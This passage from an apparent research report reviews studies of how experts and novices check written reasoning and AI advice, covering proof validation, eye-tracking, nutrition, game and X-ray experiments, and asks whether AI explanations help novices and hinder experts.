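Designers could still use learning scores as a rough guide if the displays that taught people most also led to the best decisions. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments that measured both learning and decisions. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each nutritional fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, came up in three questions. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with help from a simulated AI or one of two comparison displays, and the third measured what they knew afterwards.

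Gajos and Mamykina calculated immediate benefit from the question with the display and learning from the one that followed it. Both are normalised changes from the first question. When scores improved, the formula was:

normalised change = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

A person who went from 50% to 75% correct would have closed half of the gap to a perfect score, which gives 0.5.

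| Experiment | What participants saw | Immediate benefit | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI recommendation and explanation before choosing | 0.341 | 0.206 |
| 1 | Right-or-wrong feedback after choosing | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| 1 | Feedback and explanation after choosing | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| 2 | AI recommendation and explanation after a first choice, with a chance to change it | 0.391 | 0.121 |
| 2 | Right-or-wrong feedback after choosing | 0.110 | 0.157 |
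| 2 | Feedback and explanation after choosing | 0.178 | 0.354 |
| 3 | AI explanation alone before choosing | 0.422 | 0.342 |
| 3 | Right-or-wrong feedback after choosing | 0.158 | 0.138 |
| 3 | Feedback and explanation after choosing | 0.144 | 0.320 |

In the first experiment, with 251 people, the AI's recommendation and explanation gave about twice the immediate benefit of simple feedback, but the difference in learning was not significant. In the third, with 221 people, the AI's explanation alone gave nearly three times the immediate benefit of feedback with an explanation and led to about as much learning. A replication supported the third experiment's findings.

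In the first experiment, people learned more from feedback with an explanation than from the AI's help, but they made more accurate decisions with the AI's help. A designer who chose between the two displays by learning scores would therefore have picked the worse one for making decisions.

The comparison is not entirely fair because participants in the feedback conditions saw nothing helpful until after they had chosen. This timing accounts for much of the difference in immediate benefit. The simulated AI was also always right, although participants had been told it was right only most of the time, so the experiments could not measure over-reliance or d′. The participants had no special expertise in nutrition. The results show that a learning score is a poor substitute for a measure of decisions, but they don't show that experts check better when they see more reasoning.

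The second experiment is more relevant to vigilance. Participants who made their own choice before seeing the AI's advice learned no more than those who received simple feedback. Yet Gajos and Mamykina note that Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that asking people to choose first reduces over-reliance. They suggest that choosing first may prompt people to think harder about what they already know without absorbing much from the AI. If they are right, a display can make people better at resisting wrong advice while teaching them almost nothing. This remains tentative because the evidence on over-reliance and the evidence on learning come from separate studies.

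Gajos and Mamykina divided the participants in the third experiment and its replication by need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. Among participants who saw only the AI's explanation, those high in the trait learned more than those low in it (0.388 against 0.255). The two groups did not differ significantly with either kind of feedback. A display that leaves the conclusion to the reader may therefore work best for people who enjoy mental effort, whatever their expertise.

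Even within a single learning experiment, the expertise reversal effect can appear on one measure and not on another. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (Rey and Fischer, 2012) tested 93 students, randomly assigned to be "novices" or "experts", on both retention and transfer. According to its abstract, it replicated the reversal for transfer but not for retention. The effect therefore can't be assumed to appear in a task that requires no learning.

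Later research on AI at work also suggests that there can be a trade-off between understanding and output. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that ways of working that preserved their understanding tended to reduce task completion. Experts more often broke tasks down, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted or reviewed the output superficially. The sample is too small for firm conclusions about expertise, but passive reading looks like more of a danger for the novices in this group than for the experts. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) suggests that experts' mental models may protect them from verification failures, and calls for studies comparing people at different levels of expertise.

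### Reversals in medicine and sport

The objection so far has been that the expertise reversal effect concerns learning, while checking is a kind of performance. Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas (2012), in *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance*, weaken that objection by considering the instructional findings alongside findings from medicine and sport. Medical students sometimes recall more about a case than experienced doctors do. In sport, novices perform well when they concentrate on their technique or on accuracy, while the same conditions hold back experts, who do better when told to be fast. Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas argue that some mechanism in each field disrupts experts and helps less experienced people, and they look for common origins.

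The medical finding supports hiding an AI's reasoning less strongly than it first appears to. Schmidt and Boshuizen gave a 270-word description of the heart infection case to 120 people, ranging from first-year health sciences students to internists. Among those who had three and a half minutes to read it, the medical students recalled more of the case than the internists. But diagnoses became more accurate with each level of expertise. When people had only 30 seconds, the students' advantage in recall disappeared.

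A diagnosis is closer to a verdict than recall is, and the experts did best on diagnosis. All the groups also read the same text, so the comparison can't show that experts would have done better with less of it. In a second experiment, Schmidt and Boshuizen asked people to spend either 30 seconds or three and a half minutes saying everything they knew about the disease before reading the case. The extra preparation made no difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses.

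The internists' recall suggests one risk for checkers. The internists produced about five times as many summaries as the sixth-year students, and a phrase such as "septic condition" could stand for 26 propositions in the text. A doctor who compresses an AI's reasoning in this way might overlook a single detail that does not fit. Schmidt and Boshuizen put no false details in the case, so their results can't show how often this would happen.

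The sporting evidence is closer to the kind needed to argue for shorter displays, because it concerns performance and compares two conditions for both experts and novices. The usual explanation is that experts make practised movements largely automatically, and attending to each part interferes. A golfer who thinks about the angle of her club while putting may disrupt a stroke she would otherwise have made well.

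Some checking may work like this. A radiologist who senses at a glance that something is wrong with a scan resembles the golfer more than an accountant does when he traces a figure through six lines of calculation. Having to go through an AI's reasoning line by line before giving her verdict could make the radiologist's verdict worse, even if she understood every line and had working memory to spare. The accountant has no such automatic judgment to disturb, and he needs the six lines to check the figure.

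## How do experts and novices find errors in written reasoning when no AI is involved?

The teaching experiments described so far did not ask anyone to decide whether the material was correct. Two other kinds of research use reasoning that may be wrong. Some researchers have students study flawed solutions, hoping the students will avoid the same mistakes later. Others ask students and mathematicians whether a proof is valid, which is verification in this report's sense.

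### Learning from flawed solutions

A lesson on fractions might include the sum 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and ask the student to find and correct the mistake. Researchers call this an erroneous example. A student who has worked out why she can't simply add the tops and the bottoms should be less likely to do it herself.

Studying erroneous examples improves learning slightly on average. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or with problem solving. The average effect on learning was g = 0.136, where g is the effect size d corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied erroneous examples did better than about 55% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no benefit.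 Erroneous examples helped more when the material explained the errors or prompted students to explain them. Some studies find no benefit. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues added erroneous examples to an online fraction tutor and saw no improvement in undergraduates' learning.

Even these studies usually measure what students know afterwards, which may have little to do with how well they spotted the error. A student who is fluent in fractions sees at once that 2/5 is wrong, since it is less than 1/2, and learns nothing from the exercise. Another student misses the error but learns a good deal from the explanation. Students asked to correct a mistake also know that there is one, so they can't wrongly reject a right answer, and the exercise yields no false-alarm rate or d′.

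In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) measured how accurately people found and corrected errors in programs. They treated this accuracy as a possible link between the example and later learning. For verification, the detection scores would themselves be of interest, especially if researchers compared people with more and less prior knowledge.

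Prior knowledge seems to matter for learning from errors. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle (UMPI), covers a 2025 review by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer of 40 studies. It reports that the benefits depend on what learners already know, the prompts they receive and the complexity of the task. UMPI suggests moving towards error analysis as students gain expertise. This would give more knowledgeable students more flawed reasoning to examine, which is not what one would expect if experts should see less reasoning.

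### Eight students and four short proofs

Every attempt at a proof is a chain of written steps that should establish its conclusion, so checking one is close to checking an AI's reasoning. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four short arguments for the same theorem: if n² is divisible by 3, then n is divisible by 3. Other students had written the arguments. Selden and Selden regard one as a correct though awkward proof and the other three as failures. One of the failures runs roughly like this:

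Suppose n² is a multiple of 3. Then n = 3m for some positive integer m. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²), which is a multiple of 3.

The second line already says that n is a multiple of 3, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The algebra after that is correct, so a reader who checks only the algebra will find no errors. On first reading, two of the eight students judged this argument correctly and four called it a proof. Selden and Selden think the students were mainly checking local details and overlooking the structure of the argument.

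The students gave verdicts at four points in an interview of about an hour. Between verdicts, the interviewer, who taught their course, asked about their reasoning without telling them whether any argument was a proof. The students could also reread all four arguments together.

| 32 verdicts (8 students, 4 arguments) | First verdicts | Final verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15 (46%) | 26 (81%) |
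| Incorrect | 8 | 6 |
| Unsure | 9 | not allowed |

The improvement is less impressive than it looks from the percentages. Wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six, and the larger change was that students could no longer answer that they were unsure. If they had tossed a coin for their nine unsure verdicts at the start, they would have had about 61% correct. Three of the four arguments were flawed, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 75%, and a general readiness to reject could explain much of the final score of 81%.

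Some students did reason their way to a better verdict. One read the argument above aloud and said she thought it was a proof. After several questions and half a minute of silent concentration, she changed her mind and pointed out that the argument started in the wrong place. The questions, rereading and extra time may all have helped, and Selden and Selden had no comparison group to separate their effects, but she improved without receiving a more detailed proof.

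### What mathematicians do with the same arguments

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave the four arguments to eight mathematicians and asked them to think aloud. Six finished all four in less than ten minutes. One mathematician rejected the circular argument without needing the remaining steps once he reached the second line and saw that the author had assumed the conclusion.

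The mathematicians then read up to four harder arguments, at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. Across both sets, Weber counted 225 cases in which a mathematician read a claim they could reasonably have judged. In 122 of these, just over half, the mathematician accepted the claim immediately and without comment. They rejected the claim in 20 cases and could not decide in six. In the remaining 77, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the claim. Only six of these 77 cases came from the easy arguments.

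The eight mathematicians handled familiar steps very quickly and slowed down when the material became harder. None specialised in number theory, the subject of the arguments, and four could not determine whether one step in a correct, published proof was justified. They are a good example of professionals whose expertise does not cover every line they have to check.

The mathematicians often settled doubts informally. In 15 of the 77 cases, they worked out what was in effect a small proof of the doubtful step. In 33 they gave a looser justification, and in 19 they relied on examples. To check the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, one mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true, but with this check he would also have accepted a false claim that held for a = 2.

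*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year undergraduates, all from Loughborough University. Participants judged the same four arguments and two harder ones while a camera recorded their eye movements.

| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
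| Divisibility by 3, muddled algebra | 12 | 9 |
| Divisibility by 3, correct according to Selden and Selden | 5 | 7 |
| Divisibility by 3, with a missing reason | 7 | 14 |
| Divisibility by 3, assumes its conclusion | 12 | 7 |
| The integral of 1/x, found by taking a limit | 6 | 7 |
| Infinitely many primes of a certain form, one false line | 12 | 10 |

The mathematicians rejected all three arguments with clear mistakes every time. The students rejected them in 26 of 54 verdicts, or 48%.

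Inglis and Alcock did not score the verdicts as right or wrong, because the validity of the other three arguments is open to dispute. But a rough calculation is possible if Selden and Selden are right about the one they call correct. The students rejected the argument 39% of the time when it was correct and 48% when it was clearly wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.2, barely better than guessing. The mathematicians rejected the correct argument 42% of the time. On these figures, the mathematicians were much better than the students at catching errors but no better at accepting a sound proof. However, one sound proof is far too few to establish this.

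### When experts disagree

Five of the 12 mathematicians rejected the argument that Selden and Selden had called correct, and the group split evenly on the integral. Such disagreement is surprising in mathematics. Weber (2015) later collected statements by philosophers and mathematicians that everyone in the field agrees on what counts as a proof.

Some objections were about style, such as one mathematician's complaint that the author had most of the ingredients but had put them in the wrong order. Other objections were mathematical. The argument about the integral relied on a property of the number e without defining e or the logarithm, and one mathematician thought the argument was probably valid but left a lot of assumptions hidden.

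Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the disagreement. Some mathematicians may have missed problems that others noticed, in which case a short conversation should resolve it. Alternatively, mathematicians may hold different standards for how much an author has to spell out. If so, a researcher who uses such arguments to test checkers will count some differences in standards as mistakes. An expert who rejects an AI's answer because it skips a step would appear to under-rely on the AI, even if she believed the answer.

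### A missing reason

One of the four short arguments shows how missing detail can make checking harder. It starts from n² = 3x, rewrites this as n·n = 3x, and concludes without giving a reason that 3 divides n. All eight of Weber's mathematicians knew that this follows because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. They still struggled to decide whether the argument counted as valid, largely because they didn't know which theorems the student could assume. Five eventually rejected it, with reservations.

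The same argument would be wrong for 4, which divides 2² but not 2. The two arguments would differ on the page only in the numeral, because the reason one works and the other fails is unstated. A mathematician who supplies that reason herself learns that the conclusion is true, but not whether the author knew why, because she has checked her own reasoning instead of the author's. That may be enough to judge the answer, but it gives her little basis for deciding whether to rely on the same author for the next problem.

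Among the Loughborough participants, 14 of the 18 students and seven of the 12 mathematicians rejected this argument. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, students may have been more suspicious because they couldn't fill the gap, while the mathematicians could and some gave the author the benefit of the doubt.

Participants in the studies by Weber, Selden and Selden, and Inglis and Alcock saw each argument in only one version, so none of the three studies shows how a proof's level of detail affects people who check it. Inglis and Alcock do discuss how it might. If a proof gives no reason for a step, the reader has to notice that one is needed, work out what it is, and judge whether it holds. If the proof states the reason, the reader only has to judge it. They recognise that stating the reason might help weaker students but distract stronger ones, and they cite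 Kalyuga's research on expertise reversal in learning as grounds for expecting this, but their experiment did not test it.

### Where mathematicians look

The eye movements give some indication of what extra detail might do. Students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in how long they spent on the six arguments, but students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae and mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about six minutes on the formulae, and the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words, which usually express the logic.

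Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines more often than students did, 79 times per argument compared with 53. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for the reason that connected one line to the next, and they tested this on the argument about primes. They counted how often a reader went from a line back to the one before it and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times on the steps that needed a reason than on those that did not, while students did it 5.0 more times.

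Experts don't necessarily read less than novices when they check reasoning. These mathematicians put more effort into the connections between lines, and they would have had nothing to connect if a display had shown only the conclusion. A display that spelled out every connection might save them this work or tempt them to stop doing it, and the eye movements are compatible with either result.

People's own accounts are a poor guide to how they check reasoning. Several of Weber's mathematicians said that they first read through a proof for the general picture, then went back for the details. At Loughborough, mathematicians spent on average half of their reading time before first looking at the last line, which is inconsistent with skimming. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. The arguments were short, so she may still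 scan longer ones. But Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded mathematicians reading whole research papers and again found no evidence of skimming. If a company asks its experts how much of an AI's reasoning they need to see, their sincere answers may not match what they do.

One further result supports applying the research on learning to verification. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, recorded the eye movements of experts and novices when told to check a proof and when told to understand it, and found negligible differences between the two instructions. If people read in much the same way for both purposes, text that gets in a learner's way might also get in a checker's way. However, eye movements show where someone looks and for how long, not whether she is trying to remember a line or refute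 it. Readers of proofs may also be unusual, because people who study mathematics learn to question each step even when they trust the author.

### What experts learn to ignore

Experts may learn to skip redundant text, although cognitive load theory predicts that it burdens them because they have to process it. In the 1990s, Haider and Frensch proposed the information-reduction hypothesis, which holds that people learn with practice to distinguish relevant from redundant information and to ignore what is redundant wherever they can. For example, a bookkeeper who has checked thousands of invoices may look straight at the quantities and prices and never read the supplier's address.

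Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö (2011) tested this idea in *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations*, a meta-analysis of eye-tracking studies. They combined 296 effect sizes from 819 experts, 187 people of intermediate skill and 893 novices in fields such as sport, medicine and transport. Their measure is a correlation between −1 and 1, where a positive value means experts scored higher than novices.

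| Eye-movement measure | Correlation with expertise | Data sources |
|---|---|---|
| Number of looks at relevant areas | 0.53 | 8 |
| Length of each look at relevant areas | 0.27 | 15 |
| Number of looks at redundant areas | −0.31 | 3 |
| Length of each look at redundant areas | −0.43 | 8 |

All four results fit the hypothesis. The finding that experts look at redundant areas less often has the least evidence, from three data sources with 65 people in total. The studies used pictures, films, diagrams and simulations, and an expert may find it easier to ignore part of a picture than a sentence in the middle of an argument.

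Gegenfurtner and colleagues also use "redundant" differently from the teaching research. They define redundant areas as those with information irrelevant to the task, such as the address on an invoice, whereas a step that a checker already knows can still be relevant. Their meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that experts ignore irrelevant information, but it doesn't show that experts ignore familiar steps when their task is to check them.

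If experts skip what they don't need, a long display should do them less harm than cognitive load theory predicts. They would lose a little time deciding what to skip but keep their working memory free. The benefit of a longer display would shrink with expertise but not reverse.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also compared studies that used pictures with text annotations to studies that used pictures without them. The studies measured how well people performed a task, which is closer to verification than a learning test is. Experts were more accurate than novices in both cases, but the correlation between expertise and accuracy was 0.35 with text and 0.48 without. Gegenfurtner and colleagues had predicted a smaller gap with text, partly because text might help novices and partly because of the expertise reversal effect. A smaller gap could mean that novices did better, experts did worse, or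 both, and the correlations don't distinguish between these possibilities. The annotated and unannotated pictures also came from different studies with different tasks.

Skipping checks is sensible as long as errors stay where the checker has learned to expect them, but it can miss errors that appear elsewhere. Suppose the bookkeeper has stopped checking the tax line because her invoices all come from software that has never miscalculated it. If an update introduces the wrong tax rate, she will approve the invoices, while a trainee who still works through every line may notice the error.

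The argument about primes tests this danger well because its false line resembles a true one that mathematicians often use. The argument is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its fifth line is that any number with this remainder is divisible by a prime with the same remainder. That is false, since 9 leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor is 3. The corresponding claim about a remainder of 3 is true, and a standard textbook proof relies on it. A mathematician who recognised the pattern could easily have taken the line for granted, and everything after it follows correctly.

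All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument. They did not have to name the faulty line, so some may have objected to something else, but their eye movements suggest that they examined the steps closely. Familiarity evidently didn't make them careless here. But they had come to the laboratory only to judge six short arguments, at least three of which contained a clear mistake. A professional who checks AI answers all day may read dozens of sound ones before she meets an error, which would give her far more opportunity to learn to skip the line that contains it.

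## Do AI explanations help novices and hurt experts?

In one experiment, explanations from an AI helped less skilled people and slowed more skilled ones, much as the teaching research would predict. But the participants were building a house in a video game, not judging whether an answer was correct. In studies where people judged an AI's advice, explanations instead helped experts somewhat less than other people, or made little difference to anyone's accuracy.

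### Explanations during teamwork

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, asked 30 people to build an 89-part house in Minecraft with an AI partner. The partner could fetch wood and stone and make tools, but only the human could build. The researchers measured success by how quickly the pair finished.

Each participant built the house with three partners. Participants believed the partners were different, but all three ran the same program, and only the on-screen display changed. One display gave no explanation. Another gave a short phrase for the partner's current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood". The third showed a decision tree, a branching diagram of the conditions under which the partner chose each action.

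The explanations did contain usable information. In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Both the phrases and the trees improved their understanding of how the partner made decisions, and the trees also helped them predict what it would do next.

Paleja and colleagues measured expertise by having each builder first complete the house alone. The solo times fell into two clusters, and they called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Even the novices knew the game, since everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Like most teaching experiments, the study measured task-specific expertise.

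Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with no explanation, but not with the decision trees. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display showed how the partner guessed what the human was doing, in addition to how it chose its own actions.

This comes close to a full reversal, but the novices' gain came from the phrases, whereas the test for experts appears to have combined the phrases with the trees. That test therefore doesn't show that the phrases alone slowed experts down. The groups were also small, the researchers formed them after seeing the solo times, and the result for experts only just reached significance (p is about 0.04). Another experiment of the same size could easily fail to reproduce it.

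Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful partner would do, so paying attention to the display hurt them more than it helped. This explanation is similar to the idea of redundant guidance. However, participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. The published comparison combines experts and novices, so a rise in one group could have cancelled out a fall in the other.

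Reading time alone could explain the experts' delay, without any overload, because a player stops building while she reads. If she glances at the display 60 times for two seconds each, she loses two minutes, even if she understands everything and makes no mistakes. A checker also loses time by reading, but the delay doesn't make her verdict less accurate. The explanations in the game were also true descriptions of the partner's program, and participants never had to accept or reject them, so the experiment could not measure sensitivity or criterion.

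Players also liked explanations that did not help them. As a group, they rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the partner with no explanation.

Paleja and colleagues wrote their AI partner's rules by hand. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (XAI means explainable AI), followed up with a partner that learned its behaviour through training. Their 38 participants played four 80-second rounds of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by serving soup. Fourteen people received no messages from the partner, 14 received written messages about what it was going to do, and ten heard the same messages.

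People who received messages scored 114.2 points on average, compared with 125.0 for those who received none (d = −0.51, p = 0.136). The difference is in the same direction as the result for Minecraft experts, but it could be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 25 points lower with messages to 4 points higher.

The participants were experienced gamers who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. The study had no novice group, so it can't show either a full reversal or a shrinking benefit. Familiarity with video games is also a rough measure of expertise, since someone who often plays football games may never have played a cooperative cooking game.

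Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant differences in cognitive load and suspect that the messages interfered with coordination instead. But the workload figures they report compare written messages with spoken ones, so the figures don't show whether either kind was more demanding than no messages.

Other details make redundancy a doubtful explanation. Speech is hard to ignore, while several people in the written condition said they had not noticed the messages until later rounds, so redundant messages should have done more damage when spoken. But people who heard the messages scored slightly higher than people who could read them (116.0 against 112.9), though this difference was far from significant.

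The messages were also unreliable. The partner reconsidered its next task at every moment, so it might announce one task and then do another, which made the message misleading rather than redundant. One player noticed this and began to watch what the partner did instead of relying on its messages. That player had started to verify the explanations, which would have taken attention away from making the soup.

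The messages may also have lowered scores less as people practiced. Scores rose by 9.3 points per round with messages and 4.6 without (p = 0.087). If the scores above are averages over the four rounds and improvement was steady, the gap shrank from about 18 points in the first round to about 4 in the last. The expertise reversal effect would predict the opposite, that guidance hinders people more as they learn the task. With such a small sample, this is only a hint that people need time to get used to the messages.

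### Advice that is always right

Reviewing a proposed diagnosis is much closer to verification. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave chest X-rays to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. They used medical specialty as the measure of expertise, because the second group often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them.

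Each X-ray came with a short patient history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Doctors could accept the diagnosis, modify it slightly or replace it. In some cases, arrows on the image marked the area that had led to the diagnosis. About half of the doctors believed the advice came from an AI, and the others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. A radiologist on the research team had prepared all of the advice.

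The arrows raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). Only the first gain is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the groups differ. The difference between the gains is about 2 points, with a rough 95% interval from −5 to 9 calculated from the p-values, so the arrows may have helped radiologists just as much as other doctors, or considerably less.

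The study gives little support to a full reversal. By the same rough calculation, the effect of the arrows on these radiologists lies between a loss of 1 point and a gain of 8, so any harm was probably small.

Radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were right in 94.6% of cases when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI. On the most difficult X-ray, where radiologists made more mistakes, the arrows seem to have helped them substantially. This fits the suggestion from the teaching research that even experts need guidance when a problem is hard enough. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that the written findings may have been enough to direct radiologists to the right part of the image. If so, the arrows were redundant for them but did no measurable harm.

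But the suggested diagnosis was correct every time, and Gaube and colleagues counted doctors as accurate if they agreed with it. A doctor who accepted every diagnosis without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped doctors see that the diagnosis was right, or just made them more willing to agree. Telling these effects apart would have required including some wrong diagnoses. In an earlier study that used the same cases, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice.

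An arrow also explains very little, because it shows a doctor where to look but not why a shadow there means pneumonia rather than something else. A radiologist can ignore an unnecessary arrow much more easily than a lawyer can ignore an unnecessary paragraph in an argument she has to approve.

### Distrust and redundancy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) included wrong AI advice in their study, *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and gives credit for effort, so "good job" on its own does not qualify. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, gave verdicts that were right for 16 of every 20 items.

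Participants judged 20 items without the AI and 20 with each of four displays. One showed the AI's verdict alone, and the others added written reasoning, highlights in the tutor's response, or both.

Tutors were more likely to override the AI. When they saw only its verdict, they rejected 20.6% of its right verdicts, compared with 13.4% for the other participants. They also rejected more of its wrong verdicts, 34.0% against 24.5%. These averages are enough for a rough calculation of d′ and c, where a higher c means a greater readiness to accept the AI's verdict:

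| Display | d′, tutors | d′, others | c, tutors | c, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Verdict and highlighting | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| Verdict with both | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 1.19 |

The two groups were almost equally able to tell the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones, but they differed in how readily they accepted a verdict. The figures are approximate because they come from group averages and each participant saw only four wrong verdicts per display. However, the same pattern appears with every display.

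Scepticism helps or hurts depending on how accurate the AI is. Here the AI was usually right, so the tutors' reluctance lowered their accuracy. When shown only the AI's verdict, tutors judged 70.3% of items correctly and the other participants 74.2%. If the AI had been right only half the time and everyone had rejected right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as they did in the study, the tutors would have scored about 57% and the others about 56%.

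The tutors scored 72.6% with written reasoning, 70.7% with highlighting and 72.9% with both, all slightly above their score with the verdict alone. The other participants also scored slightly higher with each kind of explanation. Neither written reasoning nor highlighting significantly affected accuracy, so the study shows neither a full reversal nor a shrinking benefit.

It is a weak test of expertise, though. An expertise reversal requires one group to know more about the task, and the tutors apparently didn't. Without the AI, they did no better than the other participants (69.6% against 71.4%). Everyone had just completed a training module on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 against 39 for the others.

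Tutors spent about six seconds on an item when they saw only the verdict and about ten when they also saw written reasoning. The increase was similar for the other participants, so designers have a reason to shorten the reasoning for both groups, not just for experts.

The study is more useful for showing how easily a researcher could mistake distrust of an AI for harm from redundant guidance. On the display with highlighting, tutors rejected 20.2% of the correct verdicts, and the other participants rejected 9.9%. If Chen and colleagues had used only that display, a reader familiar with the teaching research might have concluded that the highlighting repeated what tutors already knew, used up their working memory and caused mistakes.

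Redundant reasoning cannot explain most of the difference, because tutors also rejected more right verdicts than the others did when the display showed only the verdict. The gap was 7.2 percentage points with that display and averaged 7.4 points across the three displays with explanations.

Distrust and redundancy can occur separately, because distrust is an attitude to the source of the advice, while redundancy depends on how much of the displayed material a person already knows. A surgeon may distrust an AI because it was wrong last week, even if it now gives her only a one-word answer. Another surgeon may trust the AI completely and still lose track of its argument because it includes a page of anatomy she learned as a student.

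Distrust should mainly change the criterion, so the distrustful surgeon will reject more answers, both right and wrong. If the page of anatomy overloads the other surgeon, her sensitivity should fall, and she may more often reject right answers and accept wrong ones.

The remedies also differ. Removing the anatomy would help the overloaded surgeon, but it gives the distrustful surgeon no reason to change her mind. She might respond better to a record of how often the AI has been right on similar cases. Hiding the reasoning could even make her reject more good advice. Tutors rejected 20.6% of correct verdicts when they saw the verdict alone and 15.6% when they saw the written reasoning, although the reasoning also led them to accept more wrong verdicts.

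An explanation can create distrust, because an expert who notices a clumsy step may reject the whole answer. This makes her a better checker if clumsy steps usually accompany wrong answers. Otherwise, she will just reject more answers, right and wrong alike. In both cases, the step affected her because it gave her new information about the AI, so it was not redundant.

Experts don't always distrust AI. Radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment rated the quality of AI and human advice about the same, and they were more confident in their own diagnoses when they believed the advice came from an AI. In the earlier study, which included some wrong advice, radiologists rated AI advice lower than human advice. Gaube and colleagues think the errors may explain the lower ratings, since people tend to forgive AI mistakes less readily than human ones.

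Ma and colleagues studied 20 professionals and found that those with more data science expertise tended to trust AI more (a correlation of 0.51). One of the eight experts was in the low-trust group, compared with five of the 12 novices. A researcher who wants to know whether distrust explains experts' verdicts therefore has to measure it directly rather than infer it from their expertise.

### What experts bring to a review

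An expert's own knowledge should be especially valuable when an explanation may be wrong. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) had 136 people identify birds from photographs. They measured expertise with a test on six birds and classed 83 people as experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 as non-experts, who averaged 39%. A test like this is a firmer basis for judging expertise than a job title, as the tutoring study illustrates.

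Participants named the bird in each of 12 photographs, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and could change their own answer. The explanation was either a sentence about the bird's appearance or a set of three similar photographs. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six. In each group of six, three explanations fitted the AI's answer and three did not. One faulty explanation, for example, mentioned a grey head on a species that doesn't have one.

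| | Correct before seeing the AI's answer | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, sentence | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8% | 43% |
| Experts, sentence | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photographs | 46% | 55% |

The AI alone scored 50%, so non-experts would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. Experts scored higher than the AI and higher than they had alone, so they must have accepted some of its right answers and rejected some of its wrong ones. They were also more likely than non-experts to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it.

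Morrison and colleagues found that correct explanations, compared with incorrect ones, made non-experts more likely to replace a wrong answer with the AI's right one, and made less difference to experts. They didn't vary the amount of explanation, so this only resembles a benefit that shrinks with expertise. Everyone saw an explanation for every bird, so the study can't show whether experts would have done better with the AI's answer alone.

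The comparison also covers only birds that the participant first got wrong. An expert who mistakes one small brown bird for another is not an expert on that bird, even if she knows hundreds of others. She may still know which features to check in the photograph, but she can't compare the AI's explanation with a description she already knows.

The explanations in these experiments were all short. By 2026, AI agents could carry out an entire data analysis, and their users might have to review pages of code, results and commentary. The professionals in Ma and colleagues' study used an agent to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, and had 30 minutes to finish. The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left.

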